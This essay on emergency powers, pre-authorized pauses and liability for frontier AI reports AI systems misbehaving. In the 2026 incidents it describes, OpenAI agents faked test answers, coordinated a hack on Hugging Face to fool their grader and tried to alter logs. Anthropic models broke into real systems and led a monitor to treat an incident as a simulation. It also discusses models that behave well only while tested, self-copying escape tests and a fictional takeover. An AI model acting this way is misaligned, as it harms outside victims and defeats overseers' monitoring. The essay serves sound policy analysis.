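*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that, contrary to the usual pattern, unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. Being democratic therefore did not guarantee that a government would obey its own rules in a crisis. Autocrats may have had less need to break the law because it already let them do what they wanted.

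Supporters of emergency powers could accept some abuse if the powers saved lives. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) tested whether they do, using data on natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, with up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the powers it gives the executive in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared deaths, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected and differences such as national income.

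More people died in disasters where the executive gained more power. A typical difference in the score, about 0.18, was associated with roughly 16% more deaths (e^(0.807 × 0.183) ≈ 1.16). The power to suspend rights had the clearest link with deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt had expected the opposite, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for expanding their power. Rafael Trujillo, for example, used a hurricane to impose martial law and emergency taxes in the Dominican Republic, which he ruled as a dictator for three decades.

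The pattern is better supported than the explanation for it. Deaths did not differ detectably between governments that declared an emergency and those that did not, which is odd if the harm comes from abusing the powers a declaration brings. Countries with permissive constitutions may also differ in ways the comparison missed, and we can learn only a limited amount about dangerous AI systems from earthquakes. The study is still good evidence against assuming that a leader with more power will save more people.

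A state of emergency can also last long after the events that caused it. When Ackerman wrote, Israel had been in one for 56 years, because a simple majority in parliament could renew it every year.

### The Trinity test

The closest precedent for risking everyone's life comes from the Second World War. On 16 July 1945, American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Some had earlier worried that the explosion might make the air hot enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere burned.

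The physicists studied this in secret by comparing the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that radiation would carry away. If the losses were always larger, the reaction would die out. The calculations suggested that they always were, and the project's leaders went ahead.

A year later, Emil Konopinski and two other physicists set out the argument in a written report. Even with assumptions that exaggerated the danger, they concluded that nobody could reasonably expect the reaction to spread. But they conceded in their final sentence that the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations", and that further work was "highly desirable". Häggström, who treats Trinity as a forerunner of releasing risky AI models, quotes that sentence and tells the story as though the report came before the test. The report is dated August 1946, so nobody at Trinity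 could have ignored it. Part of the remaining doubt also concerned bombs much larger than the one tested at Trinity.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* is more reassuring. It says physicists already knew that the atmosphere could not ignite, and that by then Enrico Fermi was taking bets on the end of the world only as a joke. The physicists were confident, and later calculations proved them right. But they were checking the safety of their own project, and secrecy prevented anyone outside it from finding a mistake. Before further tests in 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, warned that outsiders would find it hard to accept any argument for taking even a slight risk of such a disaster.

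The secrecy was reasonable because a public discussion would have told enemies about the bomb. But the emergency had changed by the time of the test. The United States began the project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The war with Japan continued, but no rule required anyone to ask whether it justified the same risks.

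Even the President had little control over what followed. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, notes that Harry Truman learned of the project only after taking office that April. The memo he read at his first full briefing assumed that the United States would use the bomb on Japan. The Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff approved the order to drop it, and Truman played no part in drafting that order. He could have stopped the bombing, but only by interrupting a plan that was already under way.

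### Ten minutes to decide

Truman took control of the remaining bombs in August 1945, and Knight-Boyle thinks Truman's earlier exclusion was probably a major reason. The president's sole authority to decide whether to use nuclear weapons became official policy in 1948 and has lasted 78 years. The arrangement therefore began partly as a way for an elected politician to restrain generals.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, which could leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan wondered how anyone could apply reason in that time. But the president's authority also covers using nuclear weapons first, even when nobody has attacked.

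Officers must refuse an illegal order, which is some protection. But Knight-Boyle explains that missile crews would not know the reason for a launch order, so only a few senior officers could judge whether it was legal. In 1974 the Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about Richard Nixon's state of mind that he told commanders to check any launch order with him or Henry Kissinger first, though they had no legal duty to do so.

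Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who wrote *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, thinks nuclear weapons have largely undermined the separation of powers, because one branch of government can now kill millions of people without the others. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports her point that Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war, has not formally done so since atomic weapons were invented.

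In a Harvard speech published by The Nation as *In the United States, Just 1 Person Has the Power to Kill*, Scarry contrasts the enormous number of people a nuclear weapon can injure with the tiny number who decide to use it. She considers Donald Trump particularly reckless, but thinks the arrangement would be catastrophic under any president, "even in the hands of the best of men". She adds that the government tells citizens very little about nuclear weapons and then dismisses their protests as uninformed.

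The usual defense of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike is that nuclear weapons prevent war because enemies expect the United States to strike back. Enemies might doubt this, the argument goes, if the president had to win a vote first. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, adds that having a single decision-maker prevents commanders from launching on their own. In the terms of the unilateralist's curse, sole authority reduces the number of people who could each start a nuclear war from possibly dozens to one.

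This reply is fairly strong in the case of retaliation, but not decisive. American submarines would survive a first strike, so a president could wait until the missiles had landed and still strike back. Waiting would also avoid starting a war over a false alarm, and there were several during the Cold War. Scarry rejects deterrence altogether and quotes a former head of US Strategic Command who said it rested on "unwarranted assumptions".

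The reply is much weaker for a first strike, since a president choosing when to start a nuclear war usually has time to ask Congress. Several bills would require the president to do so. Defenders answer that American allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to keep the option of using its own first. That may be a reason to keep the option, but it does not explain why one person should control it.

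The comparison with presidential control of nuclear weapons does little to support AI companies' case in any event. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when the president never uses the weapons. A company that deploys a dangerous AI system to stay ahead of a rival has already taken the risk, which makes it closer to a president ordering a first strike.

### Emergency powers over AI

Four features make the Roman and Ackerman models easier to defend than the Trinity decision or the president's launch authority. Someone other than the person using the powers must agree that there is an emergency, from the start in Rome and within two weeks under Ackerman's plan. The powers also expire, other people can check their use, and ordinary government then resumes. An emergency pause on an AI system could have all four features, though it would be hard to build most of them into an emergency deployment.

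| Condition | Deploying a suspect system | Pausing it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else confirms the emergency | A regulator could declare the emergency, but companies now judge it for themselves | Inspectors could declare it and a separate agency could enforce the pause |
| Clear end | Works only if people can still switch the system off | The order expires on a set date |
| Review | May come too late | Can happen while the system is off |
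| Return to normal | Impossible after a loss of control | Possible, though not for patients who died waiting |

A small group might rightly decide on a few emergency deployments. Suppose a hostile AI were disabling hospitals, and only another, barely tested system could stop it. Once an independent regulator had confirmed the emergency, a government might let specialists run that system for two days on computers they could disconnect. This would resemble a Roman dictator's power to repel an invasion. Using the same system to win a commercial race would be more like an offensive war, which the dictator had no authority to start.

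The committee in *AI 2027* met none of the conditions when it voted to keep using Agent-4. Its own members decided that the race with China was urgent enough to justify the decision, they set no date for stopping, and nobody outside the committee could reverse it. By the time anyone might have wanted to return to normal, Agent-4's successor was in control.

Ackerman's voting rules would need some adjustment for an AI pause. They make an emergency harder to prolong, which is sensible when the emergency keeps innocent people in prison. In a pause, they would let 21 of 100 legislators restart a dangerous system after six and a half months, even if nobody had made it safer. But the legislature would have had time to pass an ordinary law by then. An emergency order could therefore expire quickly, as long as the system stayed off until the legislature had voted on it.

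## Laws that authorize rapid decisions in advance

If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, American stock exchanges normally halt all trading for 15 minutes. Regulators introduced the first version of this rule after the crash of October 1987, and the rule halted trading four times in March 2020. Nobody had to deliberate on those days, because regulators had decided years earlier when trading should stop and for how long.

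Legislators could pre-authorize some AI decisions by passing a law that lets officials take specified fast actions later if specified conditions are met. Legislators can spend a year debating a rule that officials can then apply in an afternoon. In Ackerman's plan for emergencies, by contrast, the legislature votes only after the executive has started using its powers.

Authorizing rapid decisions in advance answers much of the argument that AI moves too fast for anyone but a small circle to make the decisions. This is harder to set up for AI than for share trading, because there is no public measure of how dangerous an AI model is comparable to a share index. A law about AI has to define what officials should look for and whose assessments they should rely on.

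### A model that fails on Monday

Suppose a law requires frontier models to take an official loss-of-control test. Government evaluators give each model 100 chances to copy itself to a computer outside the company, and legislators have set the limit at one attempt. A company's newest model makes four attempts.

The law must first specify the trigger, the test result that allows officials to act. This is hard to choose because results vary by chance. In 100 runs, a model that attempts the tested behavior 1% of the time on average will sometimes do so two or three times, and one that averages 5% will sometimes do so only once.

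| Attempts that trigger a stop | Chance of stopping a model that tries 1% of the time | Chance of missing a model that tries 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 26% |

Legislators can choose between these rows months before the choice affects any particular model, when nobody knows which company it will hurt. Since a brief stop does far less harm than a loss of control, they might reasonably set the trigger at two attempts and require a longer test afterwards.

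Somebody must then certify that the evaluators ran the test properly. The company would lose money by certifying a failure, and the official who issues the order may want to look tough or please a president, so in this example two scientists from a panel outside the agency check the records and sign a certificate on Monday afternoon. Their independence would need protection. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

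The law should also list the permitted actions. On Monday evening, the head of the agency orders the company to stop running the model, both for customers and for its own research, and to preserve the model's weights and records. The agency may not delete the model, take over the company or shut down other labs. The company must also be able to carry out the order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* recommends that organizations practise switching their systems off and find out what else would stop working. A hospital that relied on the model, for example, would want this information before the shutdown.

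The first order expires after 72 hours, which is long enough for 1,000 more runs. With a limit of 25 attempts, this longer test would misjudge either kind of model in the table less than once in a thousand. The model makes 52 attempts, so the agency may extend the order once, for 30 days.

Meanwhile the company can ask a court to review the order. The judge has to decide only whether the model made 52 attempts in a valid test, not whether it could take over the world, and courts are good at answering that sort of factual question. The law should give the judge a deadline of perhaps a week. In 1952 the courts took eight weeks to reach a final ruling that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills.

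Finally, the law must specify who can end the stop, so that neither the company nor the president can do so alone. The company may retrain the model and restart it once the outside panel certifies that it passes. If the model still fails after 30 days, it stays off until the legislature votes to allow it.

A law like this might have stopped Agent-4 before the committee in *AI 2027* met, but only if Agent-4 had failed the test. A capable model may recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Legislators could therefore add a trigger that relies on human judgment, such as a sworn warning from several of the company's researchers. A warning is weaker evidence than a failed test, so it might justify only a two-week stop while outsiders investigate.

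### Bills, proposals and one law in force

By early December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for such powers, and none had passed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

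| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who may block | What they may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary | Releases that seem unacceptably dangerous, with emergency halts |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The new regulator | Release of any advanced model it has not approved |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | The federal government | Dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
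| Anthropic's June proposal | Company's proposal | The government, after an outside assessment | Deployments that pose unacceptable risks in four areas |
| Amodei's November principles | Outline | The government | Releases, and training or use inside a company |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission | Access to the EU market |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a sponsor from each party. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

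The draft's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Even if the President signed it on January 1, 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028, long after the date by which Amodei feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Until then, the Secretary would hold the most drastic power in the Act, probably without many of the standards and evaluations that should guide its use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the emergency power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and one official would have to judge what that meant.

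The President might not sign any of these bills. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a Columbia professor of public affairs said he expects the administration to veto AI regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company may not release an advanced model until it has approval, so a slow regulator delays the release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticizes a proposed framework with the opposite default, under which developers could release a model if government testers missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models through under that framework, whereas it would hold up safe ones under MONITOR. MONITOR's default is better when delaying a safe model loses some months but the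 harm from releasing a dangerous one could be permanent. But the approval requirement applies to release, so a model like Agent-4, which did its damage from inside the company, might not need approval.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Its original version reached the House in July, seven weeks after a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and her Republican partner on the original has not formally joined it. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organizations to check models. Without binding federal standards, though, officials might have to work out what counts as dangerous at the moment they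 block something.

Another July bill shows how a loosely worded trigger can fail to limit officials. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors proposed it in response to an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But a system can be capable of catastrophic harm without being about to cause any, just as a nuclear power station can. The secretary of homeland security could probably apply that description to every frontier model on the market.

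Anthropic's June proposal, which accompanied an essay by Amodei, is more precise about what it covers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compares the system he wants to the regulation of aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that companies would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and have an independent evaluator. A rating and assignment system would keep them from shopping for a lenient one.

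The June proposal would let the government block only deployments. By November, Amodei wanted it to have the power to block training and use inside companies too, through a defined process that would prevent what he called "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Only the November version clearly covers a committee that wants to keep an unreleased system running. His five principles are risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the whole industry's pace.

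Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But the law may not cover such testing. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think it falls under an exemption for research.

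### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. In September he had already suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the possibility that the big companies wanted rules that would keep new competitors out.

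Anthropic's June proposal gives this charge less support than one might expect. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, so a start-up with ten employees would be exempt.

It is easier to be suspicious of controlling the whole industry's pace. If every company had to improve at the same limited rate, the leaders would tend to stay ahead, and Anthropic is one of them. A rule can be good for the public and still profitable for whoever proposed it, so Anthropic's financial interest doesn't make the idea wrong, but it does mean that somebody else should set the limit.

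Many of the companies' critics also want that. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Sacks, meanwhile, praised the voluntary White House accord, which leaves companies freer to write their own rules than any of the three bills would.

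### Powers that outlasted their purpose

Congress has delegated rapid decisions many times, and some of those laws worked very differently from how it planned.

In 1973 a Senate committee reported that the United States had been in a declared national emergency for 40 years, and that about 470 legal provisions gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president could still declare an emergency alone, but had to name the laws granting the powers used, and the emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could also end an emergency at any time by a majority vote in each house, without the president's signature.

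Congress lost the power to end a national emergency without the president's agreement because of an immigration case. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him remain. The House of Representatives voted to deport him anyway, using a veto that immigration law gave it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can make such a decision only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto. Congress changed the National Emergencies Act to match in 1985, so ending an emergency against a president's wishes now requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

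In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress refused him the money. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Any 21 legislators out of 100 can eventually end an emergency under Ackerman's rules, whereas American law lets 34 senators keep one going for as long as the president likes. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

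An AI law should therefore make an official's powers expire unless Congress votes to renew them, rather than depend on Congress to cancel them. *Chadha* permits this because a renewal is an ordinary law. Expiry should end the official's power to issue new orders without automatically allowing a dangerous model to be switched back on.

The 2001 authorization of military force had no expiry date. Congress passed it three days after the attacks of 11 September, with only one vote against. The White House had asked for power to prevent any future terrorism, but Congress refused. It let the president use force only against those "he determines" had planned or aided the attacks, and anyone who harboured them. But the words "he determines" let the president both use the power and decide whether its condition had been met. By 2014 President Obama was relying on the law to bomb Islamic State, which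 had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting its Syrian branch.

Congress did better with the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The Act lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done more than fifty times, so legislators have had regular chances to change the law. In 2020 President Trump used it to order ventilators from General Motors. In a use nobody could have foreseen in 1950, President Biden invoked it in 2023 to make AI companies report their largest training runs and safety tests.

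The Act's broad wording made that possible, but it also meant Congress had never debated whether AI companies should have to report these things. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. A law about AI would have been much harder for one person to undo.

### What legislators cannot foresee

Amodei used to oppose detailed AI laws. In 2023 and 2024, he thought that writing them too early would create pointless paperwork and miss the most serious risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. The EU's experience partly supports this view. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, without rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add those rules during the negotiations.

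Even a precise rule can become obsolete. Suppose Congress adopted Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year. After two years, a company could build a model as capable as one at the original threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

Legislators can deal with some of this by defining the harm themselves and letting an agency update the tests and thresholds. The agency would need good information. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would help provide it by having a federal centre track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own.

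Flexible wording, however, can return the real choice to the executive. Bureau of AI points out that officials must judge rather than measure whether a model poses a "serious and immediate danger" under the SAFE AI Act, and the same is true of the "emergency" in which California's recommendations would allow an immediate shutdown. Two honest officials could disagree about the same model, and a dishonest one could use that discretion to threaten a company that had criticized the president.

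A law can combine precise and broad wording, since neither is good enough by itself, by giving officials more power when the trigger is clearer. An official who only suspects danger might be able to stop one model for two weeks. A certified test failure might justify 30 days, and anything longer would need a vote. If an event fitted none of the triggers, officials could use the two weeks to bring it to the legislature. They would still have to use their judgment, but a bad decision would do limited damage.

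### A licence to take the risk

If legislators give officials the power to stop dangerous models, that does not mean they have approved every model the officials leave alone. Similarly, a law that lets police stop drunk drivers does not permit sober drivers to run people over. A company whose model passes a required test therefore can't conclude from that result by itself that the law has authorized the model's release.

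Amodei seems to agree, at least about compensation. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

Under the MONITOR Act, the government would have to license a release, so it would share responsibility for the risk. Aviation regulators also approve machines that occasionally kill people, but they have decades of crash records to go on, and people who distrust aeroplanes can usually avoid flying. A regulator licensing a model that might kill everyone would have no such records, and nobody could opt out of the risk. To authorize that risk, legislators would at least have to decide themselves how large it could be, because that is the most important decision in the law.

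They would also need a test that could detect such a risk. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 100 runs, we can be about 95% confident only that it tries in less than 3% of runs. Showing that it tries less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs with no attempts, and the model might still behave differently outside the test. Passing the test is therefore a reason not to use an emergency power, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe enough for anyone to approve its release.

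A power to stop AI systems should not extend to forcing their use. A president might try to use the Defense Production Act to make a company supply a model the company considered unsafe, though lawyers would dispute whether the Act went that far. Congress could prevent the dispute by prohibiting such orders in any new law.

A national law also cannot accept a risk on behalf of people outside the country, and the boundary problem makes it hard even to decide which foreigners should have a say. This limit matters little when Congress stops a model, because an American company has no right to endanger Indonesians. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but Europeans would still be in danger if it escaped from a data centre in Texas. An American licence would not give the company Europeans' permission to impose that risk, and even a European licence as well would not give it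 Indonesians' permission.

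## Accountability when the outcome cannot be undone

No law can anticipate every decision about AI, so someone will always have to use their judgment. Societies let surgeons and government ministers do this partly because they may have to answer for their decisions afterwards. An AI executive could ask to be treated the same way, deciding freely now and accepting punishment if the decision turns out badly.

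Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If a patient dies unexpectedly, for example, the surgeon has to explain the operation to an inquiry. The inquiry may protect future patients by barring her from operating again, but it cannot undo the death.

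### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to account for their models breaking into the computer systems of real organizations during hacking tests. The damage was limited rather than catastrophic, and every court and regulator was still there to question the companies, so this was about as easy as accountability for AI is likely to get.

The largest incident occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its models could solve a set of hacking problems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They had already worked out how to fake answers to the test, and attacked mainly to learn how to fool the program that graded them.

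The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, and admitted this publicly a day later. By then, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI therefore could not take Bovens's first step, explaining its conduct, for about a week, because it did not know its agents had carried out the attack.

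OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three more break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims the company could reach had not noticed anything. In August, preparing for an outside review helped Anthropic find a fourth break-in that its first search had missed. Anthropic found it while collecting records for the testing organization METR, before the review had begun.

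Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because its prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but outsiders had depended on it for both explanations. If it had kept quiet, at least two of the victims might never have learned that they were victims.

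| | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic models' four break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, months later in some cases |
| Outside investigation | Three people, six days on site | METR, eight weeks with a possible extension |
| What investigators could study | Mainly the events of 7 to 13 July | Records from outside the dates of the incidents, and confidential information from staff |
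| Official action by early December | Subpoenas from at least three states, questions from the EU | Questions from the EU |

Both companies chose their investigators and agreed the terms with them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report points out. The investigators received about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. But OpenAI had asked them to look at only one week in July, although the agents' misbehaviour had begun in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own investigation found that its training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack.

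Public officials had more power than METR but moved more slowly. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama sent a subpoena that month, and California followed in the autumn (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Delaware sent a subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's new corporate structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

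The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The formal investigations it reportedly plans could slip from December to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies.

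Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, officials were still establishing the facts, and apparently neither company had paid a fine. Careful investigations take time, and these may still lead to penalties. However, the largest fine the Commission could impose is a modest 3% of yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

### Nobody left to ask

After a catastrophe, each of Bovens's steps would be much harder. The company would hold most of any surviving evidence, and the AI system might have tampered with it. OpenAI's agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed its most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as a simulation.

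The forum that would hold the decision-makers to account might also be gone or powerless. If everyone is dead, nobody can hold an inquiry. If an AI system has taken control, people might know who was to blame but be unable to act on it. In *AI 2027*, Congress had subpoenaed OpenBrain before the committee voted to keep using Agent-4, but nobody could have enforced a subpoena after the takeover.

Courts and parliaments would still exist after a disaster that killed ten million people. They could find out what had happened and punish someone, but no punishment would be proportionate to the harm.

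### A company worth 150,000 lives

American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay about 0.002% of this if it gave up everything it had. That would cover 150,000 deaths, and the company would pay nothing for any beyond that number.

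Suppose this company could release a model with a 99% chance of earning $300 billion and a 1% chance of killing ten million people. The expected harm is 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion, so the release would be terrible for the public. But the company cannot lose more than the $1.5 trillion it is worth, so its expected liability is only $15 billion, against expected earnings of $297 billion.

Suppose a delay costing $20 billion would remove the danger entirely. The delay would cost a fiftieth of the harm it prevented. A company that cared only about money would still refuse it, because the delay would save the company only $15 billion in expected liability. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", meaning it cannot pay what a court would order.

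The threat of a lawsuit adds no deterrent against causing human extinction, because shareholders would lose everything whether or not the law made the company liable. Executives would still have reason to be careful, since their own lives would be at stake. But their willingness to take that risk would not protect everyone else, just as a taxi driver who tries to jump a rising drawbridge endangers his passengers even though he is in the car too.

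### Six votes and no culprit

Even a surviving court might struggle to say who was responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson argues that blaming whoever is in charge, or everyone collectively, distorts the idea of responsibility. He would judge each official by whether they helped cause the result and acted willingly, and would examine their excuses one at a time.

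Each of the six committee members who voted to keep using Agent-4 can truthfully say that switching sides would not have changed the outcome. The vote would have been tied 5–5, and OpenBrain would presumably have kept using the system because it was already doing so. If that excuses one of them, it excuses all six, and nobody is responsible for the decision. Braham and van Hees call this a "responsibility void".

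*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) argues, in reply to Thompson and others, that philosophers have been too quick to find gaps in responsibility, and that individual responsibility need not disappear when people act together. One test is whether a person's vote was a necessary part of some group of votes that was enough for the result. Six people voted to keep Agent-4 running, and five votes were enough. Each of the six belonged to a group of five that would have fallen short without them, so all six helped cause the result.

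Different people can also be responsible for different parts of the outcome. The chief executive devised the compromise, and other people supplied the test results or the estimate that DeepCent was two months behind. The committee could make it easier to tell who is responsible for what by recording each member's vote and reasons, and by naming one person beforehand to answer for each piece of evidence.

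A company might also blame the AI system. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is relying on this law in its September suit against OpenAI. The suit seeks to prevent further hacking, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

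### Charging for near misses

If nobody can be held accountable after a catastrophe, people will have to answer for taking the risk beforehand, while courts still exist. The law already treats drunk driving this way, since police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using lawsuits over smaller accidents to hold AI companies accountable for catastrophic risks. If an AI system caused harm that a company could pay for, but could easily have caused harm that nobody could pay for, a court would make the company compensate the victims and add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either.

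Suppose a company's testing methods carry a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and a 20% chance of a lesser incident that ends up in court. The expected harm from extinction is $80 billion. To make the company bear that cost on average, the court would have to charge it $400 billion each time the lesser incident happened. A company worth $1.5 trillion could just about pay that, and would have a strong reason to improve its tests.

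If the risk of extinction were one in a thousand, the damages would have to be $400 trillion. Even if a near miss were certain to come first, taking all the company's assets would cover an extinction risk of only about one in 53,000. Near-miss damages could therefore make companies take small risks of extinction seriously, but they cannot cover the full expected harm from the large risks that worry people most.

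American courts would also have to change their approach. The Supreme Court ruled in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. If a hack did $5 million of damage, the ruling would usually limit the punitive award to less than $50 million. A judge would also need an estimate of the chance of extinction, and experts disagree enormously about it.

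Huge damages would give companies a reason to hide their near misses. Anthropic might have been less willing to search its records for a break-in its victims had not noticed if finding one could have cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. Weil's proposal would work better alongside a legal duty to report incidents, with a harsher penalty for concealing them. It would also fail if a capable system behaved well until it was sure of winning, because there would be no near miss for the courts to punish.

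### The nuclear insurance pool

Weil would also require AI companies to carry insurance, as nuclear operators must. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a nuclear power station has to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $165 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion.

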